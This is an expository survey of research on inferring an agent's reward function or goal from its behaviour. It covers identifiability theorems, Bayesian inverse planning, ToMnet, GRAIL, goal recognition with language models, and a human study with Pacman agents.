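There is one such equation for every state and action, and only two unknown numbers per state. Cao and colleagues proved that if the two problems differ enough, the equations fix the reward function up to an added constant. Their definition of "enough" is hard to check directly, but Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) turned it into a calculation in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each action a, they place the matrices I − γ₁T¹_a and I − γ₂T²_a side by side, where T¹_a and T²_a hold the transition probabilities in the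 two environments, and then stack the results for all the actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank is the number of independent equations. It can't reach 2|S|, because the agents' behaviour can't reveal the constant.

If the agents differ only in their discount factors, the test is simpler. The observer stacks the differences T_{a₁} − T_{a₂}, T_{a₁} − T_{a₃} and so on into one matrix, which must have rank |S| − 1. It has this rank when only constant functions of the state have the same expected next value whatever the agent does. Consider a ring of six cells, coloured alternately black and white, where the agent must step left or right each time. Every step changes the colour of the agent's cell, so a bonus for white cells would arrive on every other step whatever the agent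 did and would never affect its choices. The rank is 4 instead of the required 5, and watching agents with different discount factors won't reveal the bonus. In a ring of seven cells, the colours can't alternate all the way round, and the rank is the required 6. The ring of six also reaches the required rank if the agent can wait as well as move, because it can then choose to stay on white.

Rolland and colleagues show that when the reward depends only on the state, the same test determines whether one agent is enough. So in the ring of seven, an observer could recover the reward function up to a constant from one agent's behaviour, if they knew in advance that the reward depended only on the state.

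A deadline can also provide the kind of evidence that a second environment would. On the last step of an episode, the agent's choices reflect only immediate rewards and any known final reward. Cao and colleagues proved that when actions have deterministic outcomes and the agent can wait in its starting state, an episode one step longer than the journey to the farthest state is long enough to determine the reward function up to a constant. The result requires that the reward function doesn't change over time and that the observer knows how the agent acts at each point before the deadline. An agent that doesn't know how much time is left would not provide this evidence.

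In many realistic settings, an observer can't recover the whole reward function, no matter how many environments or how much data they have. Rolland and colleagues considered states that include something the agent can't influence, such as the weather or the stock market. If the agent earned a point for every rainy day, nobody could tell from its behaviour, because it can't do anything about the rain. This ambiguity seems harmless as long as the weather stays out of the agent's control.

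### Choosing what to test

Amin and Singh asked how fast an observer who could set the environment's rules at will could learn the reward. Their method first finds the states with the highest and lowest rewards. It pairs up the states and lets the agent stay or switch to the other state in the pair, so that the agent shows which it prefers. One experiment can test all the pairs at once, halving the number of candidates for the best state. The method finds the worst state in the same way.

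In each remaining state, the observer then lets the agent choose between staying forever and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best state otherwise. If the agent gambles, the observer raises α in the next experiment, and if the agent stays, the observer lowers α. The value of α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. Each experiment halves the remaining uncertainty for every state at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the acceptable error. With 100 states and an error of 0.01, about 21 experiments would be enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven rounds of gambles.

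Few experimenters have that much control, so Amin and Singh also tried a restricted version in which the observer could only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. They tried to infer the rewards from a single maze in 1,300 ways, varying the maze and the settings. Even the best of these got at least one cell wrong by more than 5 points on average. An agent in one maze may walk to the best cell from everywhere, which fits equally well with the other cells being worthless or some of them being worth a small detour. Walls can force the agent to choose between the best cell and a nearer one. In one of Amin and Singh's illustrations, walls block the short routes so that the best cell is at least 11 steps away and another is at most four, and the agent goes to the nearer one.

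The same approach works in the corridor. If we lengthen it to seven steps, some starts are one step closer to the apple than to the pear. C takes the pear from those starts, so y is at least 1.11x. Together with C's behaviour in the original corridor, this puts y between 1.11x and 1.23x.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, devised a method for choosing which of a fixed set of environments to observe an agent in. It estimates how much each environment could still reveal about the reward function, given the agent's behaviour so far, and picks the most informative one. They tested it on 100 random mazes with three possible goals. A version that chose actively from the start was as accurate after 20 demonstrations as a method that took the mazes in turn was after 100. Surprisingly, it often picked mazes in which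 the agent couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze of this kind, the agent wandered at random, which showed that all the cells it could reach were worth the same.

Choosing environments well helped only when they differed in what they revealed about the reward. When Villin and colleagues used ten environments that all revealed the same thing, every method did about equally well. They also proved that if none of the available environments reveals some aspect of the reward, more demonstrations in them can't reduce the error this causes in a new environment where that aspect matters. They tested only small environments, and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of known features and that the observer knew how random the agent's choices were.

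Richer feedback has a similar limit. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) considers a teacher who can rank any two paths through one environment, correct the learner's path or stop it midway, as often as the teacher likes. The paper proves that some wrong reward functions can still fit all this feedback if another environment allows comparisons that the first one doesn't. Its example uses two small grids that differ only in the layout of their white and grey cells. Every reward function that fits the best behaviour in the first grid also fits the best behaviour in the second, but some that fit in the second don't fit in the first. The first grid therefore rules out more reward functions, so an experimenter who can use only one should use that one.

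When several agents share an environment, changing an agent's companions can replace changing the environment, because the other agents are part of the environment's rules from that agent's point of view, and different companions behave differently. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) studied agents that care to some degree about each other's rewards. The test for whether two groups reveal enough about these agents' rewards is essentially Rolland and colleagues' rank condition. Adding one agent to a group of n is enough to form three groups in which every agent appears at least twice.

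### Choosing from a list in one environment

A single environment is therefore the worst place to recover a reward function without a list of candidates. A goal identification test also uses a single environment, but an observer who has such a list can in principle score 100%. A Boltzmann-rational agent with known λ and γ has exactly one policy for each reward function, so an observer with enough computing power could work out the policy for every candidate and see which one matches the agent. Infinitely many other reward functions also fit the behaviour, but they don't matter because they aren't on the list. The experimenter only needs to ensure that no two candidates lead to the same policy and that the observer sees the agent in states where the policies differ.

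Inferring rewards from optimal agents is complicated by the fact that a reward function can make several policies equally good. In the corridor, where the apple is worth x and the pear y, A's behaviour requires y to be at most 0.66x, C's requires y to be between x and 1.23x, and B's requires y to be at least 1.52x. These ranges overlap only where both rewards are zero, so the three agents are easy to match to a list of their three reward functions. If we add a fourth reward function worth 1 for the apple and 0.6 for the pear, an observer can't tell from A's behaviour which of the two A was trained on.

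The theorems of Cao, Rolland, and Amin and Singh apply when the reward function stays the same and the environment changes, whereas the goal identification test changes the reward function and keeps the environment the same. An observer who matches A to "1 for the apple, 0 for the pear" is right, but only because the list had no entry for an agent that also likes pears. The two agents would behave differently in a corridor with no apple, and the observer couldn't tell from A's behaviour so far which behaviour to expect.

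How precisely an observer needs to recover an agent's reward function depends on what they want it for. Skalse points out that someone who only wants to imitate an agent doesn't need its true reward function, while someone who wants to understand its motives does. Predicting what the agent will do in a new environment requires more than imitation, but not necessarily the true reward function. Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which any reward function that fits two agents in two environments will also produce the best policy in a third, even when the true reward remains ambiguous. For games between agents, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) likewise aims for a reward function that leads to approximately the same strategic behaviour, rather than the exact one.

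An experimenter could combine the two designs by training an agent on each reward function in each of several environments, then showing the observer all the agents that share a reward function. This would test whether the observer can predict behaviour in an environment they haven't seen. Training a separate agent for each environment matters because the theorems assume that the agent scores well on its reward function in every environment, and a network trained in only one maze may be unable to navigate another.

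### Reward functions that fit for the wrong reasons

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) showed how much a learned reward function can differ from the true one while still agreeing with it in training. They trained neural networks to predict the reward for each step an expert took. This was an easier task than IRL, because the networks received the true rewards as labels and didn't have to infer them from behaviour.

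In one environment, an agent had to reach a goal block that appeared in either the top left or the bottom right corner of a grid. The true reward was 1 when the agent covered the block and 0 otherwise. The trained network's outputs almost matched this reward, but they barely depended on the image from before the step, which was needed to tell where the block had been. Michaud and colleagues suspected that the network was only detecting whether a goal block was visible after the step. This works just as well in training, because the block disappears from view when the agent covers it.

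They tested the idea with images that would never occur in the game. When they removed the block, the network gave a reward of about 1, as if the agent had arrived. When they put a block in both corners and had the agent reach one, the network gave about 0. With many blocks, the output was strongly negative.

Even so, agents trained on this reward function did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true one. They also did so in a new version of the grid with a goal in both corners, where the network's outputs were plainly wrong. The network output about 0 for standing on a goal and slightly less everywhere else, and this difference was enough to send the agent to a goal. Even a high return in a new environment therefore doesn't prove that the reward function is right.

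Michaud and colleagues found a similar shortcut in the Atari game Seaquest, where their network responded to the score display. In Breakout, another Atari game, the network responded to the ball, probably because Breakout's score display updates one step too late to be useful. Removing the score from Seaquest made the network's outputs much noisier, but an agent trained on those outputs still played fairly well.

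To show how the reward function learned in the grid could fail, Michaud and colleagues imagined adding an object that removes every goal block when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and earn no true reward. If the candidate goals included both "reach the goal block" and "make the goal blocks disappear", no observer could tell them apart in the original grid, because the agent does both when it covers the only block. Adding the object before training would make them easy to distinguish.

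## How can a program infer which goal an agent is pursuing?

An observer with a list of candidate reward functions still has only a limited number of moves to judge from, and an agent that sometimes makes mistakes will make some moves that fit the wrong candidate. The observer therefore needs a way to combine weak and conflicting evidence. The standard approach, Bayesian inverse planning, starts with a model of how an agent with a given goal would act and uses Bayes' rule to infer the goal from the agent's actions.

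### Weighing the candidates

Before seeing any behaviour, the observer gives each candidate R_i a prior probability P(R_i). The observer then multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that reward function would have taken each of the observed actions:

P(R_i | actions) ∝ P(R_i) × π_i(a₁|s₁) × π_i(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π_i(a|s) is the probability that an agent pursuing R_i takes action a in state s. For a Boltzmann-rational agent, this probability is proportional to exp(βQ_i(s,a)), where Q_i is the expected return under R_i. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood. The sign ∝ means that the observer divides the results by their sum, so that they add up to 1, to get each candidate's posterior probability. The environment's randomness also affects how probable an episode is, but it contributes the same factor for every candidate, so it cancels out.

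Suppose a maze has a series of forks, each with an apple on the left and a pear on the right, and the choice at one fork doesn't affect the next. The three candidate reward functions are "apples", which gives 1 for an apple and 0 for a pear, "pears", which does the reverse, and "either", which gives 1 for either fruit. If β is 1.39, an agent trained on "apples" is exp(1.39), or about 4, times as likely to turn left as right, so it turns left with probability 0.8. An agent trained on "either" turns left with probability 0.5, and one trained on "pears" does so with probability 0.2.

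If the agent goes left, left, right, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for "apples", 0.5³ = 0.125 for "either" and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.032 for "pears". With equal priors, dividing by the sum gives posteriors of about 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11. Each left turn multiplies the odds of "apples" against "either" by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each right turn multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, so one right turn almost cancels two left turns. After eight lefts in ten forks, in any order, "apples" reaches about 0.87, "either" falls to 0.13 and "pears" is practically ruled out.

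If "apples" is the correct goal, its odds against "pears" grow by a factor of about 2.3 per fork on average and reach 99 to 1 after about six forks. Its odds against "either" grow by a factor of only about 1.2 and take about 24 forks to reach 99 to 1. The number of moves an observer needs therefore depends mostly on how similar the closest alternative is to the correct goal.

Some forks provide no evidence. If there is an apple on both sides, a left turn has probability 0.5 under all three candidate goals. Whichever way the agent turns, the observer multiplies every likelihood by the same number, so a thousand such forks would leave the posteriors at 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11. If there is an apple on the left and nothing on the right, a left turn has probability 0.8 under both "apples" and "either", and 0.5 under "pears". That fork provides evidence about "pears" but doesn't help to separate "apples"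 from "either".

Equal priors are correct if the experimenter picks the agent at random. An observer who thinks there is only a 1% chance that anyone would train an agent to die needs evidence favouring that goal by 99 to 1 to consider it as likely as not. The result also depends on β, the agent's assumed rationality. If the observer set β to twice its true value for the agent in the maze, "apples" would predict a left turn with probability 0.94, and the single right turn would look like strong evidence against it. After left, left, right, the posteriors would be 0.29 for "apples", 0.69 for "either" and 0.02 for the third goal. The posteriors add up to 1 even if the agent is pursuing none of the listed goals.

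### Comparing the calculation with people's judgements

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, tested whether this calculation describes how people judge goals. They told 16 people that a moving dot was an intelligent alien heading for one of three marked squares, A, B or C, on a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. A wall, sometimes with a gap in it, stood in the way. The animation paused partway, and people rated how likely each square was to be the goal.

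Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal, so it treated every detour as a mistake. The second allowed the goal to change along the way, and the third allowed a subgoal, like a shop someone visits on the way home. The fourth was a simple rule that picked a goal based only on the direction of the alien's latest move. In a second experiment, people saw a longer stretch of the path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third experiment, they watched complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting point. The table gives each model's correlation with people's answers.

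| Model | Goal so far | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the latest-move rule did almost as well as the best model because the latest move was a good clue to the goal in most displays. The two differed when the wall had a gap. The short way to B, in the bottom right corner, was then through the gap, while the short way to A, in the top right, was around the wall. When the dot went around, people rated A nearly twice as likely as B, even at a point where its latest steps suited both goals equally. The latest-move rule gave the two goals about the same rating there. When the wall had no gap, the shortest routes to A and B were the same until the dot had passed the wall,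 and until then people gave the two goals similar ratings. Like the forks with an apple on both sides, this stretch of the path fit both goals equally well.

The third experiment illustrates how priors prevent overfitting. Any path can be fitted perfectly by some series of subgoals, so the model gives a lower prior to goals with a subgoal. It infers a subgoal only when the detour is large or when the alien passes through the same square from several starting points. People's predictions followed the same pattern.

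These correlations measure agreement with people's judgments, which can be wrong. The experimenters also drew the paths themselves instead of using trained agents. The model that best fits people's ratings in the first two experiments might even do worse at identifying trained agents' goals. A trained agent's reward function doesn't change during an episode, so an observer who assumes that goals often change will give too little weight to early evidence.

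Davidson, Todd and colleagues, in *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment*, measured how often the calculation identifies the right goal. They asked people to invent goals for a game in which the player launches a ball at bins, boxes and conveyor belts, write down how to score each goal, and take at least six shots at it. The researchers turned each goal into a short program that could score any shot. A shot combines one of 100 powers with one of 360 angles, so they could simulate all 36,000 shots and score each one exactly under every goal. They also smoothed the scores across neighbouring shots, so that a near miss counted as evidence for a goal.

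The program received one person's shots and a list of two to eight goals invented for the same level. It picked the right goal more often than chance at every list length, but it made many errors even though it had the exact rules of the game and every scoring rule. One likely reason is that it had no accurate model of how people aim. It treated every shot as an attempt at the best possible shot, but some players may have been showing a range of possible outcomes, and many missed.

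### Learning about agents from other agents

A program can learn from examples how agents plan, instead of assuming it. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced a neural network called ToMnet to do this. One part condenses recordings of an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers that describes the agent. A second part does the same for the current episode so far. A third part combines the two to predict the agent's next action, which object it will eventually take and where it will spend its time. Training on recordings of many different agents adjusts all three parts together to improve the predictions.

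The agents lived in grids of 11 by 11 cells with random walls and four coloured objects. Taking any object ended the episode. Each agent planned perfectly for its own reward function, which usually put nearly all the reward on one object and a small penalty on every move. ToMnet never saw the rewards, but when Rabinowitz and colleagues limited ToMnet's description of each agent to two numbers and plotted 100 agents, the agents formed groups according to their favourite object. This happened even when ToMnet only had to predict the next action. An agent's preference helps predict what it will do in a new grid, so the network learned to encode it.

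ToMnet also learned when a choice was weak evidence of an agent's goal. In one experiment, a fifth of the agents received a very large penalty for each move and generally took whatever object was closest. After seeing an agent travel to a distant object in one episode, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek the same object from anywhere. After seeing an agent take the nearest object, ToMnet predicted, less confidently, that the agent would again take something nearby.

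Rabinowitz and colleagues then used three kinds of agents trained by deep reinforcement learning: blind agents, agents that saw a five-by-five area but had no memory, and agents with both sight and memory. For each kind and each of four favourite objects, they trained ten networks with different random seeds, which made 120 agents for ToMnet to learn from. They tested ToMnet on another 120 agents with new seeds, so it couldn't succeed just by recognising individual agents.

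When the researchers restricted how much information the descriptions could hold, some of the numbers represented the kind of agent and others its favourite object. ToMnet also split the agents without memory into two groups that its designers hadn't known about. One group explored clockwise and the other anticlockwise, each following the walls on one side. This difference in behaviour is real but unrelated to the reward function. For the blind agents, the descriptions contained nothing about favourite objects, because an agent that can't see the objects can't show which one it prefers.

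In further experiments, the objects sometimes swapped places out of the agent's sight. The agent then headed for where its favourite object had been, and ToMnet correctly predicted this. An observer who assumed that the agent knew about the swap could easily have inferred the wrong favourite.

ToMnet does not name goals, though. To identify them, it would need some labelled agents to show which group belongs to which reward function. The evidence for the groups is mainly visual, and Rabinowitz and colleagues did not report how often one could read the right favourite from an agent's description. ToMnet also learns patterns specific to the agents it has seen. In a simple experiment with agents that chose their moves at random, its predictions came close to exact Bayesian inference, but they were worse for agents from a different population.

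### One learned policy per candidate

A program can also infer an agent's goal, a task called goal recognition, by learning a separate policy for each candidate goal and checking which policy best fits the agent's behaviour. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) did this with a method called DRACO, which uses reinforcement learning to train a network on each goal. These policies pursue their goals efficiently, but the observed agent may not. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) therefore trained each policy to imitate recorded agents pursuing that goal, including their detours and habits.

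The GRAIL paper tests three imitation methods. Behavioural cloning trains a network to predict the demonstrator's action in each state. GAIL trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, and AIRL is similar but also produces a reward function. To identify a new agent's goal, GRAIL compares each policy's output with the agent's actions and picks the goal with the smallest average squared error. In the maze with apples and pears, suppose each policy's output is its probability of turning left, and code left as 1 and right as 0. After left, left, right, the errors are 0.24 for "apples", 0.25 for "either" and 0.44 for "pears". This ranks the goals in the same order as the Bayesian posteriors, but the errors aren't probabilities and don't indicate how confident the observer should be.

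Elhadad and colleagues give the example of someone who can reach the grocery store by walking east then north or north then east, and always starts north because that route goes through a park. Their workplace is to the southeast. If they set off east, an observer who considers only efficiency will think the store and the workplace are equally likely destinations, while one who knows the habit will infer they are going to work. In a grid-world version with two goals, all three kinds of GRAIL identified every goal correctly from the first 20% to 40% of the path. An earlier method called GRAQL, which learns the value of each action for each goal, did no better than chance.

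In another experiment, the agents made unnecessary turns on the spot before each action. The table compares these agents with efficient ones when the program was given the first 30% of the actions. The F1 scores combine the share of a goal's cases that the program finds with the share of its guesses for that goal that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Agents | Candidate goals | GRAQL | Cloning | GAIL | AIRL |
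|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary turns | 2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Unnecessary turns | 6 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Efficient | 2 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Efficient | 6 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Imitation helped most when the agents were inefficient and there were many candidate goals. With efficient agents and two or four goals, GRAQL scored highest no matter how much of the path the observer saw. The smaller differences may not mean much, because each score averages only ten tasks and the results for GRAQL and cloning often varied widely between tasks. On a simulated robot arm with four possible targets, GRAIL scored up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO when the movements were noisy and the observer saw only 2% of each one.

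The perfect scores on agents with habits depend on a favourable set-up. Elhadad and colleagues designed the habits, and the test agents had the same ones as the agents in the training recordings. If one agent heading for the upper goal preferred the other route, GRAIL would probably infer the wrong goal with great confidence. Trained agents can easily differ in this way, as ToMnet's clockwise and anticlockwise explorers did. This is another reason to train several agents on each reward function, so that GRAIL can learn each goal from all of them.

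### Using a language model as the observer

Language models encode a good deal of information about how people and machines pursue goals, so they might be able to infer an agent's goal without planning or seeing examples. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) keeps the Bayesian calculation but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be, given a goal and what the agent believes about its surroundings.

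Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, relied entirely on a language model to pick the agent's goal. They gave it the written rules of a planning problem, such as stacking blocks or delivering packages, some or all of the agent's actions, and a list of possible goals (about 14 on average). For comparison, they used a program that works out which actions each goal requires and counts how many of them have appeared. This program was right 45% of the time with 10% of the actions and 99% of the time with all of them. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's frontier model, rose from 47% to 79%. The older GPT-4o scored 44% with 10% of the actions and 45% with all of them, and did worse in between, so it seems to have relied on which goals sounded plausible.

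The small open model GPT-OSS-20B apparently did better than either, with 67% at the start and 97% at the end. But an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, and with 10% of the actions, GPT-OSS had almost five goals tied on average, compared with 1.3 for the counting program. Much of that early advantage would disappear in a test where the observer has to choose one goal.

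### Goals that are not on a list

A language model can also write the list of candidate explanations for an agent's behaviour. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) had one write many short Python programs that could have produced an agent's moves. They then weighted the programs using Bayes' rule, assigning a high probability to the action each program predicted and splitting the small remainder among the other actions. Their method predicted agents' actions up to 50% more accurately than competing methods. But the programs describe routines, such as carrying toys to chairs, and agents with different reward functions can follow the same routine. A program that predicts an agent's actions well may therefore not identify the agent's goal.

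In *Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference*, Wantlin, Zheng and Eysenbach (2026) treated every state as a possible goal, so they didn't need a list of goals. Their program first practises in a simulator, with no rewards and no recordings of other agents. It repeatedly picks a state it has rarely visited and tries to reach it. It learns which actions lead to a state through contrastive learning, by distinguishing states that followed an action from states taken from other attempts. Meanwhile, another network learns to infer the goal of each attempt from the path. Because the program chose the goal, it always has the right answer to train on.

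The network has to account for the fact that agents pass through some places wherever they are going. Wantlin and colleagues write the posterior for a goal g, given a path τ, as

P(g | τ) ∝ P(g) × exp(r_g(τ)) / Z_g

Here r_g(τ) is the total reward the path earns if g is the goal, and Z_g is the average of exp(r_g) over the paths the agent could have taken. Suppose the agent takes a path that earns 2 whether the goal is the hallway or the attic. Half of all possible paths earn 2 for the hallway, but only 1% earn 2 for the attic, and the rest earn nothing. Z is then about 4.2 for the hallway and 1.06 for the attic. With equal priors, the attic has a posterior of about 0.8, whereas without Z the two goals would tie. Wantlin and colleagues proved that an earlier method that omits Z can attribute a demonstration to the wrong policy. Bayesian inverse planning already includes this correction, because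 the action probabilities for each candidate goal add up to 1.

In tests, the program watched one demonstration, inferred the goal and then pursued it. It earned a larger share of the demonstrator's return than earlier methods did on simulated tasks that included a four-legged walker and robot arms. This is indirect evidence that it inferred the right goals, because Wantlin and colleagues measured how well it imitated the demonstrator, not how often the inferred goal was correct. The approach also requires the goal to be a state that the agent can reach. Of the four Pacman goals, losing a life is such a state, but staying alive earns reward at every step and has no particular state to reach. For tasks such as running forward or jumping, Wantlin and colleagues had to include the walker's speed in the goal description.

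### What each method has to know

The methods differ mainly in what information the observer has to have before the test.

| Method | Rules of the environment | Candidate goals | Examples of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse planning, as in Baker and colleagues | Needed, to plan for each candidate | Listed, each with a prior | None |
| ToMnet, from Rabinowitz and colleagues | Not given | Not listed, but groups need labels | Many agents of a similar kind |
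| DRACO, from Nageris and colleagues | Practice in the environment | Listed, each with its reward function | None |
| GRAIL, from Elhadad and colleagues | Not needed for cloning; practice for GAIL and AIRL | Listed | Recordings for each goal: 7 in the grid, 150 for the arm |
| Language model, as in Gusmão and colleagues | Written description | Listed | None |
| Contrastive goal inference, from Wantlin and colleagues | Practice in a simulator | Any state | None |

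The designers of a goal identification test have almost everything in the table, including the simulator, the reward functions and as many example agents as their resources allow them to train. For the four Pacman agents, a simple program could train new agents on each reward function with fresh seeds, use their action probabilities as the likelihoods and apply Bayes' rule. A deep Q-network estimates the value of every action, so the experimenter only needs to choose β, and can pick the value that best predicts the moves of further agents trained on the same reward function.

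Each reward function needs its own β. Multiplying a reward function by ten has the same effect on exp(βQ) as multiplying β by ten, so a shared β would make agents with larger rewards look more decisive than they are. If the program were given the same recordings as human observers, its score would roughly indicate how much evidence the recordings contained. If people scored low while the program identified nearly every agent, they probably missed evidence in the recordings, whereas if the program also did little better than chance, the recordings may have contained too little evidence.

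## Can people tell which goal an agent was trained on?

Towers and colleagues showed their four Pacman agents to people, who picked the right goal 35% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The study tested four ways of explaining an agent's behaviour, and accuracy ranged from 22.5% with the worst to 53% with the best.

### How the Pacman study worked

The survey listed the four agents' goals as "eat dots", "eat energy pills and ghosts", "survive" (the agent gained half a point per timestep) and "lose a life" (the agent lost half a point per timestep). Towers and colleagues included the last goal, which people would find irrational, because someone looking for faults in an agent also needs to recognise irrational behaviour.

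The participants were 100 native English speakers from North America or the UK, recruited online and paid £5 each. They had to answer at least one of two questions about the task correctly before they could continue. Each person then answered 16 questions, four with each kind of explanation. Half finished within about 14 minutes.

Each question showed one screen from the game and explained what one of the agents would do there. The explanation could be a video clip of the agent playing on from a similar screen during its training. It could also be a chart and written summary of the rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 timesteps. The other two kinds of explanation covered only the agent's next action. One was a sentence describing the action, and the other was a heat map of the parts of the screen that influenced it most.

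| Explanation | Name in the study | Right answers | People with at least 3 of 4 right | Rated help in understanding the goal (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video clip | Dataset Similarity Explanation | 53.0% | 44 | 3.56 |
| Reward forecast | TRD Summarisation | 34.9% | 9 | 3.01 |
| Next action | Optimal Action Description | 28.7% | 8 | 3.50 |
| Heat map | SARFA | 22.5% | 5 | 3.23 |

People gave 400 answers for each explanation. By guessing, they would get about 100 right, and luck would rarely change that by more than 17 in either direction. The heat map, with 91 right answers, and the next-action sentence, with 115, are within that range. The reward forecast, with 140, and the video clip, with 213, did better than chance. About five people in 100 would get at least three of four questions right by guessing, and about the same proportion did so with the heat map.

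The study had no group that saw the game screen without an explanation, but its design reduces the need for one. Towers and colleagues took 20 screens, five from each agent's games, and explained what every agent would do on every screen. Each screen therefore appeared equally often with each right answer, so the screen alone gave no clue to the agent's goal. People who ignored the explanations would have averaged 25% correct, however well they knew Pacman and even if they refused to believe that any agent would try to die.

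Towers designed the two explanations that did best and describes them in a doctoral thesis that also includes this study, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents' Decision-Making* (Towers, 2025). This is less worrying because the scores come from an answer key rather than opinions, but it would be good to see another group repeat the comparison.

### Which goals people mixed up

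With the video clips, people did best on "eat energy pills and ghosts" (69%) and worst on "eat dots" (about 41%). When the agent's goal was to eat dots, more people chose energy pills and ghosts than dots, by 46 to 41. The 69% may partly reflect how popular that answer was, since people gave it at least 143 times in 400 although it was right only 100 times. Perhaps swallowing an energy pill or chasing a ghost is more memorable than eating dots, which every agent does as it moves through the maze.

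People even confused "lose a life" with the opposite goal, "survive". For clips of the agent trained to lose a life, only 45 out of 100 answers were right, and 21 were "survive". A short clip may contain no ghost close enough to show whether Pacman is running from it or towards it. The agent may also not have learned to lose lives well.

The reward forecast did well on only one goal, "lose a life", which people recognised about half the time because it was the only goal with negative rewards and the forecast showed the minus sign. For the other three goals, they got about 90 of the 300 answers right, or 30%, which is barely above chance. Towers and colleagues say in their abstract that the video clip was the only explanation that beat chance. That is true if an explanation has to work for every goal, but the forecast also beat chance when the answers for all four goals were combined.

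People could have got more out of the forecast than they did. Someone who looked only at its sign would always recognise "lose a life" and would guess correctly a third of the time on the other goals, for a score of 50%. The size of the rewards was also informative. An agent that gains half a point at every timestep should have an almost flat forecast, while dots and ghosts bring whole points at particular moments. But reading the forecast this way isn't inferring a goal from behaviour. The chart shows whether staying alive is worth half a point per step or five, which nobody could tell from watching the agent, because multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy.

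With the next-action sentence, accuracy was 46.5% for "survive" and close to chance for the other goals. People chose "survive" 144 times, "eat dots" 111 times, "lose a life" 86 times and "eat energy pills and ghosts" 59 times. If they had ignored the agent's behaviour, 36 of the 144 "survive" answers would still have been right by chance, so the answer's popularity explains about half of its margin above chance. Towers and colleagues suspect that people preferred to believe that agents were trying to survive or eat dots, but call for more research.

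The heat map seems to have misled people. For every goal, the most common answer was wrong. The clearest case was the agent trained to lose a life: 37% of people chose "eat dots", and no other answer got more than 25%. Towers and colleagues point out that a heat map only works if the features people think matter for a goal are the ones the network relies on. A heat map also doesn't show how a feature matters. A ghost could be highlighted because Pacman is fleeing from it or because Pacman is trying to get caught.

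### Confidence was a poor guide

Participants rated their confidence in each answer on a five-point scale. They were confident or very confident in 54% of their answers, and 38% of those were right, compared with 31% of the rest.

Most of this difference comes from the video clips. With a clip, accuracy rose from 31% for "unconfident" answers to 49% for "neutral", 56% for "confident" and 60% for "very confident". With the heat map, even confident people did no better than chance. With the next-action sentence, accuracy was practically the same at the three middle levels of confidence. Towers and colleagues describe a reverse pattern there, since the least confident answers were right 56% of the time and the most confident 21%, but these figures come from only nine and 48 answers. It seems that people could sometimes tell how good their evidence was when it was good, but didn't notice when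 they had almost none.

After each set of four questions, participants also rated how well the explanation had helped them understand the agent's goal. They rated the next-action sentence second, just below the video clip, although their accuracy with it was 24 points lower. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but their accuracy with it was the second highest.

People's scores didn't depend much on how long they took or on their background. Those who spent more time in total on the questions did slightly better (correlation 0.325). People took longer over right answers than wrong ones when given the next-action sentence, but not with the other explanations, and one such result in four tests could be luck. Age, gender, education and knowledge of AI or Pacman together accounted for 22% of the variation in scores, though some of that is probably chance, given so many characteristics and only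 100 people.

### What a low score means

The study tested explanations, so a low score doesn't show that the agents' behaviour lacked the information needed to identify their goals. The next-action sentence probably did lack it, because agents with different goals often make the same move. The reward forecast contained most of the information, but people failed to use it. The video clips are harder to judge, because the study has no score from a program on the same clips to compare with people's scores.

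The video clip, a recording of the agent playing, is also the closest the study came to showing people behaviour alone. None of the conditions showed complete games. A condition that did would be easy to add, and I expect people would do much better with it, at least on "lose a life".

The choice of screens may also have made the task harder. Three quarters of the questions placed an agent on a screen from another agent's game. An agent that gets itself caught quickly would rarely have seen a nearly empty maze, so even the most similar clip from its training might not have looked much like the screen in the question.

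Towers and colleagues list several weaknesses in their study. Some participants wrote that they found the task or the explanations confusing. Each explanation was tested with only four questions, so one wrong answer changes a participant's score by 25 percentage points. The survey did not check whether participants were still paying attention. The agents also sometimes made moves that looked like mistakes to a person who knew their goal. Towers and colleagues suggest using stronger learning algorithms and training for 200 million steps instead of ten million.

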